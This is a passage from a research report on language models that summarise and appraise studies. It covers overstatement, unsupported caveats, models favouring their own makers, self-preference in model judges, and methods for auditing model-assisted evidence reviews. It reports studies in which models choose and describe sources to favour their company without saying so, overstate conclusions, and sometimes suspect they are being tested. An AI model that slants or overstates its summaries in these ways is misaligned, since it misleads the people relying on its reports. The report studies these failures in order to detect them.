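Two people scored 73 of the conclusions to check the method. They gave the same score 58% of the time, and GPT-5 matched one of them 56% of the time, so it agreed with that person about as often as the other person did. But of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored at least 3, that person scored only 62% that high. GPT-5 also spread the systems further apart. Its average scores for Luna and Gemini differed by 1.33 points, while the person's differed by 0.75. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. A good score shows only that a conclusion fits the documents the report cites, which may be a one-sided selection.

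People also drop caveats when they summarise research. Singha Roy and colleagues cite Peters and Chin-Yee as showing that language model summaries are nearly five times more likely to overgeneralise than human ones. They don't mention that the comparison covered only medical articles and a few of the study's ten models.

### Instructions and errors in the 102-article test

In the test on the "Spanish plume" weather pattern, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM strict instructions and the full text of all 102 articles. The tools first filled in a table with one row per article, and the team compared some of the columns with a human review that the tools had not seen.

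Codex quoted 100 articles and Claude Code quoted 101, all word for word, though Claude Code gave three wrong page numbers. NotebookLM altered seven of its 101 quotations and gave many wrong page numbers.

The tools were much less reliable at interpreting the articles, including telling passing mentions from substantial discussions. Researchers use "Spanish plume" for a stream of air, a wider weather pattern or both, and the tools matched the human reviewers on each meaning in 64% to 75% of articles. NotebookLM also reported a trough ahead of a cold front in 33 articles where the reviewers had recorded none. AI safety also has ambiguous terms. "Deception" may mean any false statement by a model in one paper and a deliberate attempt to mislead in another, and a summary that merges the two will overstate what both papers found.

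The tools then wrote a synthesis on ten themes, using only the supplied articles. The prompt had six rules:

- Give a source and page for every claim.
- Label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles.
- Give analytical studies more weight than passing mentions.
- Do not treat repeated but unsupported claims as facts, or call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrate it.
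- Never guess a page number, and say so when the sources do not establish an answer.
- Finish with a list of the main claims, the sources for and against each, the strength of the evidence and the remaining uncertainty.

Two experts scored the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool wrote each one. Both gave every tool a higher average for accuracy than for insight. One expert, who had led the human review, gave Claude Code the best overall average, 4.32, and Codex the worst, 3.34. The other gave all three tools averages between 2.78 and 2.92, with Codex slightly ahead, and called the outputs "fine, but quite uninsightful". The experts gave the same score only 24% of the time, so the study does not show which tool is best.

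The rules did not prevent overstatement. When the prompt asked about areas of agreement, all three tools wrote with more confidence than the articles justified, and NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus" despite the rule against it. It also attributed a sentence to an article that did not contain it; the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. As with the questions about which approach was more promising, asking about agreement probably encourages a model to find some. Asking how far the studies agree, and on what, would be safer.

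Al Kalbani's team suspects that the rules also contributed to the low insight scores, since they penalised unsupported statements but did not require a justified interpretation. Each tool wrote only one synthesis, and the researchers tried only one prompt, so it is unclear how the tools would have done without the rules.

### Why models overstate

One possible cause is that a model blocked by a paywall may have access only to a paper's abstract, where researchers tend to be less cautious. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly researchers stated their main result in each section of articles from eight journals. The claims were weakest in the discussion in six journals, including ones on electronics and healthcare, but similarly strong throughout in the humanities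 and social science journals.

Thelwall showed that abstracts can mislead but did not test whether summaries based on them are worse. A model made all the ratings after reading each whole article at once, so it may have rated discussions lower because they are usually cautious. All the journals came from one publisher, MDPI.

Paywalls are probably a smaller obstacle in AI safety, where many papers are free preprints, but agents may not open even the free ones. In the smoothing test, Luna worked mostly from search snippets of about 585 characters, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of the pages it cited. The Claude models may have read more than their figures indicate, because Anthropic's search tool returns page content that the researchers could not see. QUEST opened most of its sources, but it had another model read them and pass on only the parts relevant to its current goal, which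 could remove the caveats.

Singha Roy's team tested this cause by giving Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents each had cited, adding instructions, or doing both. The instructions were to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, avoid conclusive language without clear support, and say when the sources don't support a conclusion. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more across 61 of the AI research questions.

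| Model | Web search | Web search and instructions | Full documents | Full documents and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 26% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 44% | 51% | 25% |

Snippets are therefore only part of the cause. A model can't report a condition it hasn't been given, and it often omits one it has been given unless the user asks. For example, Luna's original report on detecting false statements from a model's internal activity listed lower cost as an advantage. When given the documents and instructions, Luna limited the speed advantage to methods that need only one pass through the model.

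A second possible cause is that models treat unqualified statements as good scientific writing. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people 18 research conclusions in three forms: as a bare general statement ("Statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, and hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". They also gave the conclusions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-5 rated the bare statements 1.05 points more credible than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.69 points more. Both models also rated the bare statements as more widely applicable than laypeople did. Psychologists and biomedical researchers were more sceptical than laypeople on both counts.

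The ratings alone are weak evidence for this explanation, because the models also rated the past-tense and hedged versions as more credible than laypeople did. They seem to give research conclusions higher ratings in general. A question about how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect is more informative. On that question, 64% of people chose "This study suggests" and 6% chose the bare statement, while ChatGPT-5 chose the bare statement 52% of the time. It often explained that hedging makes a message harder for non-experts to use. DeepSeek mostly agreed with people, choosing "This study suggests" 56% of the time, but an earlier DeepSeek chatbot had overgeneralised heavily in its summaries, so a model's stated preference may be a poor guide to how it writes.

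Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training could produce such a preference if the people who rate a model's answers reward confident ones, but they have no direct evidence for this.

The newest results suggest that models can often recognise an overstatement they have just written. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) used 40 research questions from papers that a language-model conference had accepted after the tested models finished training, and hid those papers from the models' searches. When asked for a yes or no answer, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said this plainly only 8% of the time and usually described related work as having mostly answered the question. The gap was smaller for the other five systems, from OpenAI and Anthropic, but still at least 30 percentage points.

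The answers also exaggerated what particular papers had shown. Of 43 claims that an earlier paper came close to answering the question, 34 were wrong. When the models checked those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. Building each answer from the model's separate judgements raised Astra's rate of plain statements from 8% to 95%. Telling a model to state its judgement first helped much less, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly settled.

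Greater capability may not close the gap between a model's judgements and its answers. Across 22 models that received the same papers, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but also had larger gaps. This correlation does not show that capability causes the larger gaps. The paper's title is also a general statement of the kind that Peters and colleagues studied. A model that takes its wording from titles will overstate some AI papers even if it adds no claims of its own.

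### Caveats that the evidence does not support

Some recent models make the opposite mistake and add caveats that the source doesn't support. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review, then counted the added qualifications that were unsupported by the supplied text. OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2 rarely added any. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol added at least one to 40–60% of paragraphs about results, and GPT-6 Astra added at least one to almost all of them. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro added almost none.

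GPT-6 Astra also withdrew 7.9% of the researchers' claims. Two PhD students compared its revisions with the full papers and found that most of the withdrawals corrected overstatements, but that most of the added qualifications were of no use to a careful reader. The model stopped adding qualifications when asked only to polish the text, but added them again when asked for scientific accuracy, even without any mention of reviewers. Asking for accuracy had made most of the models from 2024 and 2025 bolder in their summaries, so the same kind of instruction may have opposite effects on different models and tasks.

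Liao and colleagues tested paragraph revision, which is not the same as summarising a study. Still, the number of hedges in a summary is a poor sign of its accuracy, because a generic hedge such as "further research is needed" fits any AI safety paper. Readers need caveats specific to the study, such as that the monitor caught 90% of sabotage attempts only when it could read the agent's reasoning.

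## Bias when a study concerns the model or the company that made it

A language model that summarises AI safety research often has to judge studies of itself, of rival models or of methods its maker uses. Claude, for instance, may have to appraise Anthropic's own experiments with inoculation prompting, and ChatGPT critical studies of OpenAI's models. A human reviewer with similar ties would have to declare them. A language model has no salary or shares, but its training could still leave it with a preference for its maker.

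Nobody seems to have tested whether a model's preference for itself or the company that made it affects how it judges AI safety studies. The closest experiments cover career advice, answers to exam-style questions, news stories and papers on other subjects.

### Choosing which studies to cite

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked for cases in which a model's own preferences influenced its answer without the user finding out. In one experiment, the user has an interesting research job at one AI company and an offer from another to lead a team for higher pay, but with duller work. The user asks only for research papers on how much interesting work matters, with a two-sentence summary of each. The team used every pairing of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as current employer and company making the offer, and collected 100 answers per pairing from each model.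 Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each summary from 0 (a clear argument for staying) to 100 (a clear argument for leaving), without being told which companies were involved. The company names have no bearing on what the research shows, so they should not affect the scores.

All the Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user would be leaving Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Google's Gemini models leaned slightly against Google.

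Claude Fable 5 showed the bias both in how often it cited a paper and in how it described it. "Crafting a Job", a 2001 paper, argues that employees can reshape a role to make it more meaningful. The model cited it in 50% of answers when Anthropic had made the offer and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its descriptions of the paper scored an average of 60 in the first case and 53 in the second. Some summaries warned that reshaping cannot fix a job that suits someone badly, while others stressed how much freedom a team leader has. Each summary is defensible, so a reader who checked the citation would find nothing wrong. Betley and colleagues picked this paper to illustrate the bias, so the gap for a typical paper is probably smaller, though they report similar effects for others.

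This experiment is the closest to an evidence synthesis because the model both chooses and describes the studies. In a summary about inoculation prompting, the same bias could lead the model to leave out the forum post that criticises the method.

Most models mentioned a possible bias in under 1% of their answers. Fable 5 mentioned a conflict of interest in 54.6% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 6.1% when Anthropic was the current employer. When it did mention a conflict, it usually didn't state whether the conflict had affected the answer, so a reader still wouldn't know which papers were missing.

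The bias also appeared in forecasts. When a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 5 to 8 percentage points lower if the company was Anthropic. The GPT models had no consistent bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about one point higher when the company was Google. Some models took the question to be about the named company, which would justify part of the difference.

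### Grading answers that carry a model's name

In another experiment by Betley's team, two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.4), received a file of ten questions with four answers each and had to pick the best answer to each question. The file attributed the answers to Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all of them, and the researchers shuffled the names before every run. The four answers differed, but the names held no information about which was best, so an unbiased grader would have picked each name 25% of the time. Each agent did 250 runs on everyday requests and 250 on mathematical proofs.

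Claude Code and Codex both favoured answers labelled with the name of a larger, more capable model and, more weakly, answers labelled with a model from their own company. Claude Code chose Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4o on both sets of questions, by 37% to 26% on the proofs. Codex chose GPT-4o over Claude 3 Opus on the everyday requests. On the proofs it picked the two equally often, though it preferred GPT-4o mini to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers did not test Gemini as a grader.

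An agent might favour its own company's models because it believes they are better. To check this, the team asked the underlying models how capable they thought each named model was. On everyday requests, Opus 4.7 rated GPT-4o above Claude 3 Opus, yet Claude Code picked Claude 3 Opus more often. GPT-5.4 rated Claude 3 Opus higher, yet the agent running it picked GPT-4o more often. On proofs, however, Opus 4.7's ratings agreed with its choices. A third agent, running Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max, favoured the Anthropic names although it had no tie to Anthropic.

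Names also affected older models' judgements, and not always in favour of their own makers. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rated blog posts under true and false model names. The name "Claude" tended to raise scores and "Gemini" tended to lower them, even when Gemini was the judge. There is therefore strong evidence that names affect judgements, but weaker evidence that models favour their makers.

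Betley's team had a model check the text that the agents would show users in 1,500 runs, and it found no mention of the names influencing a choice. The team did not check the agents' private reasoning.

The researchers then tried two instructions on the everyday requests. Telling the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the question and answer columns removed it in both. The second instruction specifies the columns, so the agent doesn't have to judge which are suitable and never loads the names.

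### Bad news about the company

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down stories that embarrass their makers. They registered their plan in advance and gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 models, three from each company. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. They asked about the stories in 25 ways, such as whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other language models scored how favourable each answer was.

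Because some stories are milder than others and some models are milder about everything, Finke and Casper estimated how much more favourable models were to their own company after adjusting for the story, model, question and judge. An estimate of 0 means no favouritism, while 1 would mean that a company's models were always as favourable as possible to their maker and as harsh as possible to everyone else.

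| Company | Estimated favouritism | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The results for Anthropic and Google fit those of Betley's team. OpenAI's models showed a small bias here but none in the career advice or the forecasts, so the kind of task seems to matter. For each of the four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest model was the least biased. The bias may be shrinking, newer models may be better at recognising a test, or the pattern may be a coincidence. The experiment does not show whether the companies intended the bias, caused it by accident or had no part in it.

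One of the stories was a blog post reporting that an OpenAI model had invented grades for applicants to medical residencies. GPT-5.5 replied that the post's evidence did not support its title, and advised the user not to treat the matter as an OpenAI scandal. Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was unusually favourable to OpenAI, but its criticism of the post may well be right. The answer is biased only if GPT-5.5 would have judged an equally weak post about another company less strictly, and nobody can tell that from a single appraisal.

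### Machine-written papers and papers about risks

Models may also favour research that reads like their own writing, whichever company it concerns. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek models write a paper from the keywords of each of 100 human-written submissions to the ICLR conference. The models ran no experiments and made up the results. Simulated reviewers running on DeepSeek-R1 gave the machine-written papers an average of 6.21 out of 10 and would have accepted 78% of them, compared with 5.94 and 49% for the human-written papers. Reviewers running on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and a small Gemini 2.5 model showed the same pattern.

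People then compared the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had outscored the human one by the most. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the machine-written one in 33.3%. This is a small sample of extreme cases, so it doesn't show how often the reviewers were wrong overall. A better test of style had a model reword human papers without changing their content. Rewording 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase nearly as large as the original gap.

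The simulated reviewers also gave lower scores to human papers with more negative words in their abstracts, such as those about bias, risks, attacks and limitations. Among machine-written papers, which kept a positive tone, more negative words went with higher scores. Li and colleagues conclude that the reviewers were averse to critical statements. The evidence is only a correlation, and papers about risks may differ from others in ways that deserve a lower score. The human papers that still failed after five rounds of revision had received about 5 out of 10 from the real ICLR reviewers, which is weak evidence that the models underrated them.

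If the pattern is real, it matters for AI safety because much of the research reports risks and failures. A paper that finds a flaw in a safeguard could score lower than an equally sound paper that introduces one. Someone summarising both would then give too much weight to the favourable result, even if neither paper concerned the model's maker.

### Hiding the names

Journals have long hidden authors' names from human reviewers. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, where hiding names reduced the acceptance rate of authors from top-ranked institutions. Language models respond to prestige too. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, gave nine models 252 ICLR papers and changed only details about the author, such as the university. GPT-4o mini rated the version from a high-ranked university higher in about 15%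 of comparisons and lower in about 7%.

The best evidence that hiding names helps comes from Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. They wrote no new text, so they could not recognise their own style.

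When the source was hidden, models did not favour their own selections after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and each judge's strictness. The remaining difference was 0.003 points, excluding two models that gave nearly everything the same scores. Models rated the same selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt described it as their own than when it described it as another model's, whether or not the description was true.

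Chae and colleagues repeated the comparison with 90 research proposals, which are closer to safety papers. Describing a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall rating by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised the novelty and excitement ratings but lowered the feasibility rating by about 0.1 points.

Asking a model to be fair seems to work less well than hiding the source. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which model they were, sometimes falsely, and asked them to rate job candidates, security software and the safety of a medical chatbot. GPT-4o rated the chatbot's safety at 4.77 if it ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When told that it was Gemini, GPT-4o gave ratings of 4.57 for GPT and 5.12 for Gemini. Across all the tasks, the models' ratings favoured the option linked to their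 supposed identity about 66% of the time. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased, which the team did in half of the tests, reduced this to 65%.

Newer models may need the precaution less. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Claude Opus 4.6 rated transcripts less than 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale when told that Claude had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a larger bias. Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it ran this test on its own models.

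The identity of a model or company is harder to hide in a safety paper than in a file of answers. Deleting "Claude" from a system card leaves the release date, the benchmark scores and the descriptions of Anthropic's training methods, any of which could identify the model. A well-known paper may also be in the appraising model's training data.

Readers also need some names to appraise a study. They have to know which model the researchers tested to decide whether the results apply to a current one, and whether the researchers work for the tested model's developer to judge any conflict of interest. One solution is to appraise the methods from a copy without names, then restore the names for these two judgments. Nobody seems to have tested this on safety papers.

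### The same safety paper with the names swapped

Most of the measured effects are small. A shift of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale would rarely change the verdict on one study. But if one model appraises every study in a synthesis, its errors would not cancel out. The effects also differed between models and tasks, so a bias measured in Claude's career advice can't be used to correct Claude's appraisal of a safety paper.

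Swapping the names in real safety papers would measure the bias directly:

1. Collect about 200 papers in which outside researchers tested one company's model. Half should report a serious failure and half a reassuring result.
2. Make four copies of each paper that differ only in the names: Claude and Anthropic, GPT and OpenAI, Gemini and Google, and "Model A" and "Company A".
3. Have models from all three companies appraise each copy in a separate conversation, using the same yes/no items, an overall rating out of ten and a short summary.
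4. Compare the ratings of the copies, and check whether the summaries keep the same findings and caveats.

This test needs no reference standard. Experts may disagree about how good a paper is, but changing the name of the model should not change the quality of the methods, so the paper should get the same rating under either name.

Including papers that report failures as well as reassuring ones separates favouritism from other effects of naming a model or company. When a paper is about Claude rather than another model, a Claude model that favours Anthropic should rate it lower if it reports a failure and higher if it is reassuring. If it rates both kinds higher, it may just consider research on Claude more credible.

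The other companies' models provide a comparison. Suppose a Claude model gives the papers about failures an average rating of 6.0 when they name Claude and 6.5 when they name GPT. If the Gemini models show a gap of 0.3 on the same copies, only the remaining 0.2 suggests bias toward Anthropic. If a model's ratings of two copies typically differ by about a point by chance, 200 papers would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2.

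The researchers should vary the authors' employer separately. Cochrane asks human reviewers to trust a company's tests of its own product less than a university's, so a model that rates the company's tests as less reliable is not biased for that reason. It would be biased only if it did this for rival companies but not for its maker.

A model may recognise an older paper and notice the swap, but it may doubt that a newer one is genuine. In Finke and Casper's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes suspected a test when a story was more recent than their training data. In one answer, Sonnet 4.6 suggested that the user was checking whether it would believe fabricated documents about Anthropic. Newer papers are still the better choice because people use models to summarise new research. The researchers should count how often a model doubts that a paper is genuine, because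 doubting only unfavourable results about its maker would also be bias.

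## Using a model in an evidence review and checking its judgements

A review team that uses a language model for appraisal should expect it to miss some flaws and to object to some sound studies. People can catch many of these mistakes if the team plans its checks before it starts. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the criteria and write them as questions with definite answers.
2. Have two people independently appraise a pilot sample.
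3. Run the model on the full text of every study, one question at a time, with a quotation for each answer.
4. Repeat the run.
5. Send disagreements to a person.
6. Have people appraise a random sample of the studies that the model passed.
7. Report all of this, including the errors.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, on AI safety studies or any others. There is evidence for most of the steps, but it comes from medicine, public policy and software engineering.

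### One score or a set of rules

The team writes the criteria before seeing the model's answers, because it might otherwise settle on criteria that are easy for the model to apply. Clear wording also raises agreement, as it did when the GRoLTS checklist was rewritten. The team then chooses whether to ask the model for one overall score or to ask it narrower questions and combine the answers into a score using a fixed rule.

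Policy Atlas is a tool that finds and summarises research for policymakers. Its report *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes how the developers first had a model rate each document out of five stars using a written rubric. The model struggled with the variety of documents and rated them inconsistently, and users often could not tell how the tool had arrived at a rating.

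The developers replaced the stars with categories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 now reads each title and abstract and sorts the document into a type of evidence, with systematic reviews at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. Each type has a base score, and simple rules adjust it, for example by lowering the score of a causal study with a small sample. Users see the category and the model's explanation for choosing it. The developers compared several models and prompts on 90 human-labelled documents, and GPT-5.2 was the most accurate, though they do not publish its accuracy.

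This is the developers' own account, and they give no figures for how much the new system improved on the old one. Their reasoning is sound, though, because when a score looks wrong, a user can see whether the model chose the wrong category or the rule is bad. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's RoB 2 ratings of 20 high-risk trials improved when Huang's team applied the tool's algorithm themselves.

An explicit rule can still measure the wrong thing. Policy Atlas bases a study's initial score on its type, so a careless randomised trial gets the same base score as a careful one. When it scores a group of similar policies, it starts from the highest score in the group and caps it if the evidence is limited, so the group's score would not show a reader whether the studies agree.

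Ranking studies by type would work even less well for AI safety, because red teaming is better at finding failures and benchmarks are better at comparing models. A safety review should base its rules for judging quality on how the researchers ran each study.

### The pilot sample

Two people should appraise the pilot studies before either sees the model's answers, to find out which questions they agree on. If they often disagree on a question, the team should rewrite it or keep it for people, because there is no settled judgement for the model to match. The appraisers also need practice. The expert who rated the studies of school achievement for van der Kuil and colleagues first rated five studies from an older set, compared the results with the original ratings and discussed problems with a second expert.

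The team can then adjust its prompt until the model handles the pilot studies well. It can't then use those studies to measure the model's accuracy, because it has fitted the prompt to them. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 evaluations covering 440 tasks. For 99.8% of the tasks, the researchers did not report locking the test set before they refined their prompts. Some had probably done so without mentioning it, but many published accuracy figures may be too high.

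A pilot is also too small to measure how many flaws the model misses. If 15% of studies are flawed, a sample of 20 contains about three flawed ones. The pilot is therefore used to test the questions, and the model's miss rate is measured in the later audit.

### Full texts, quotations and repeated runs

The model should get the full text and any separate documents that describe the method, because abstracts leave out most of what an appraiser needs. The team should list a study as not appraised if they cannot get its full text.

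Asking a model for quotations gives reviewers something to check. In *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (2024), Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues asked five models for one to three quotations per item. The models gave about one quotation per item on a nine-item form, but only about one for every two items on a 27-item form. Part of the difference may come from "no" answers, which often have no passage to quote, but long forms may also lead models to skip steps. Asking about one item at a time avoids that risk.

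The models' quotations were mostly accurate, with a median similarity of 99% to the paper's text, though some models sometimes quoted their instructions instead. A simple program can catch this by searching the paper for the quoted words. A person still has to check whether the quoted passage supports the model's answer.

Running the model several times shows which of its answers are unstable. When Adam and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini five times on the environmental studies, all five ratings were identical in 62% of cases. They were identical in 90% of cases for conflicts of interest, which a paper usually states outright, but in 32% to 47% for selection bias, missing data and selective reporting. A team that saw this pattern could have people judge those three topics. Repeat runs are inexpensive, since each cost about $0.25 per paper.

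Using a different company's model for the second run may reveal more, because the two models are less likely to share every tendency. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations, used a DeepSeek model and a Mistral model to screen abstracts independently. People then examined 303 doubtful records and dropped 223, while 802 others stayed in automatically. The review treats agreement between the models only as a sign of consistency, so someone would still need to check a random sample of those 802 records.

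The team should keep the same model version throughout the review. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Bansal and colleagues showing that a more accurate system does not always help the people working with it, because an update can fail in ways they have not learned to expect. If the model has to change, the team should repeat the pilot.

### The model as second reviewer or sole reviewer

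A model could replace one or both of the two people who normally appraise each study. The study by Woelfle and colleagues is the best-known comparison of these options, but the models it tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old.

The models rated 112 systematic reviews of children's surgery with PRISMA, which measures how completely a review reports its methods, and AMSTAR, which measures how rigorous those methods were. They also rated 56 trials with PRECIS-2, which measures how closely a trial resembles ordinary medical care. Two people had already rated all the reviews and trials and agreed on final answers, which served as the reference standard.

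In the paired arrangement, a person and a model each answered every item. If they agreed, the answer stood, and if not, the item went to a second person. For each tool, the table shows how often the best-performing model or pair reported in the abstract matched the reference standard.

| Tool | One person alone | Best model alone | Person and model, where they agreed | Answers left for a second person |
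|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89% | 70% | 96% | 35% |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 74% | 95% | 30% |
| PRECIS-2 | 75% | 55% | 86% | 71% |

The models alone were clearly worse than a person, and combining them helped only on a small part of the form. The team collected nine sets of answers from the five models. All nine agreed on 26% of the PRISMA answers, and those answers were 88% accurate, about the same as one person's.

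Pairing worked much better for PRISMA and AMSTAR. A second person would have had to answer only about a third of the items, and about 4–5% of the accepted answers would have been wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the time saved may be less than two-thirds, because someone who answers a third of the questions may still have to read the whole paper. Pairing did little for PRECIS-2, which requires more interpretation. The best model on that tool, GPT-3.5, had a kappa of only 0.04, barely better than chance.

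A model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful it will be when paired with a human reviewer. Claude 2 and GPT-4 were almost equally accurate on PRISMA, at 70% and 69%. The first reviewer's answers differed from the consensus 338 times. The published counts imply that Claude 2 gave the same wrong answer as the reviewer in 87 of these cases, and GPT-4 in 239. Pairing the reviewer with GPT-4 therefore gave answers no more accurate than the reviewer's own. A second reviewer is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and a team can check whether a model does so on its pilot sample.

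These figures probably overstate how well the pairs did, because the first reviewer had helped to set the reference standard. Later tests are also less encouraging. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (2025) found that four models were 67% to 77% accurate when using a tool for assessing studies of medical tests, and concluded that human supervision should be compulsory. Adam and colleagues found that each human reviewer exactly matched the final consensus on 87.5% to 91.4% of ratings, compared with 64.5% for GPT-5 mini. They conclude that models can flag ratings for a person to check but are not ready to be an independent second reviewer without human oversight.

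The most defensible arrangement for an AI safety review is therefore for one person and a model to appraise every study separately, and for another person to settle the differences. The first reviewer would need 100 to 200 hours for 200 studies, based on an estimate of 30 to 60 minutes per study cited by van der Kuil and colleagues. Many teams will instead use the model as the sole reviewer and check part of its work.

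### Checking a model's answers in a review of 628 studies

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) combined 628 studies of ways to make AI-written code more readable, efficient or secure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 screened titles and abstracts, and a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, removed reports that clearly did not qualify. Opus 5.5 then read the remaining reports in full, decided which to include, extracted the data and scored each study on ten quality items, such as whether it had an appropriate baseline and whether it reported variation between runs.

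Kadam, the only author, reviewed the model's decisions and corrected those that seemed wrong. A second coder, an engineer at the same company, then coded random samples without seeing the model's decisions.

| Stage | Random sample | Agreement between the second coder and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Titles and abstracts | 322 records | 91.4% (kappa 0.78) |
| Decision to include, from the full text | 186 reports | 80.1% (kappa 0.69) |
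| Extracted data | 139 entries from 124 studies | 85.6% of fields |

Kadam corrected four of the 920 extracted entries (0.4%), but the second coder disagreed with the model on 14.4% of the fields, and each entry has many fields. Some of those disagreements must be the coder's mistakes, but these are unlikely to explain so large a gap. People who read a model's answer and its reasons probably accept errors they would have avoided by answering the question themselves. A blind check of a small sample is therefore more reassuring than a statement that an author reviewed every decision.

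It is less clear how well the quality scores were checked. Kadam reviewed them, and the ten items were part of the extraction form, so the 85.6% agreement may include them, but the review does not seem to report agreement on them separately. The lowest published agreement for extracted data is 79.1%, for whether a technique had improved, worsened or not changed the code. Deciding whether a baseline was appropriate takes at least as much judgement, so agreement on some quality items could be even lower. Errors in the scores would have a limited effect because the scores affected only how much confidence to place in the findings and excluded no study.

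Two other parts of the review are worth copying. For every number attributed to a particular paper, a program checked that a quotation containing the number appeared in the source. Kadam also worked out how the model's errors could affect the conclusions. About 76% of the entries reported that a technique had improved the quality it was meant to improve. If the model had recorded results wrongly as often as the second coder disagreed with it, the true share could be between 55% and 82%.

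The review also left out 687 of the 1,777 reports it looked for because no full text was available. This avoids the error of having the model judge studies from their abstracts, but it may under-represent research behind paywalls.

Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the models that Kadam tested in a separate experiment for the project. A safety review could easily end up in the same position, with a model appraising studies of itself. Hiding model names helps where possible, and another company's model can do the second run.

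### An audit of the studies that the model passed

Kadam's second coder checked both the records the model had accepted and those it had rejected. If a team short of time checks only the studies a model flags as flawed, it leaves the model's most serious errors in place.

Suppose a review has 200 AI safety studies, 30 of them flawed, and the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 93%. It flags 18 of the 30 flawed studies and misses 12. It also flags about 12 (7%) of the 170 sound studies. So about 12 of the 30 or so studies it flags are sound, and 12 of the 170 or so it passes are flawed.

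If a person reads only the 30 flagged studies, they will remove the 12 false alarms but won't find the 12 flawed studies the model missed, which stay in the summary at full weight. The review would report that 9% of the studies were flawed, when the true share is 15%.

Now suppose a person also appraises 50 studies chosen at random from the 170 that the model passed. On average, this audit would find about 3.5 flawed studies (50 × 12/170). The chance that it finds none is about 1%, compared with about 21% for an audit of 20 studies.

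| What people read | Studies read | Flawed studies found, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the studies that the model flagged | 30 | 18 |
| The flagged studies and a random 50 of the rest | 80 | 21 or 22 |
| Every study | 200 | 30 |

The table is based on the optimistic assumption that people always judge correctly. The audit adds 25 to 50 hours, at 30 to 60 minutes per study.

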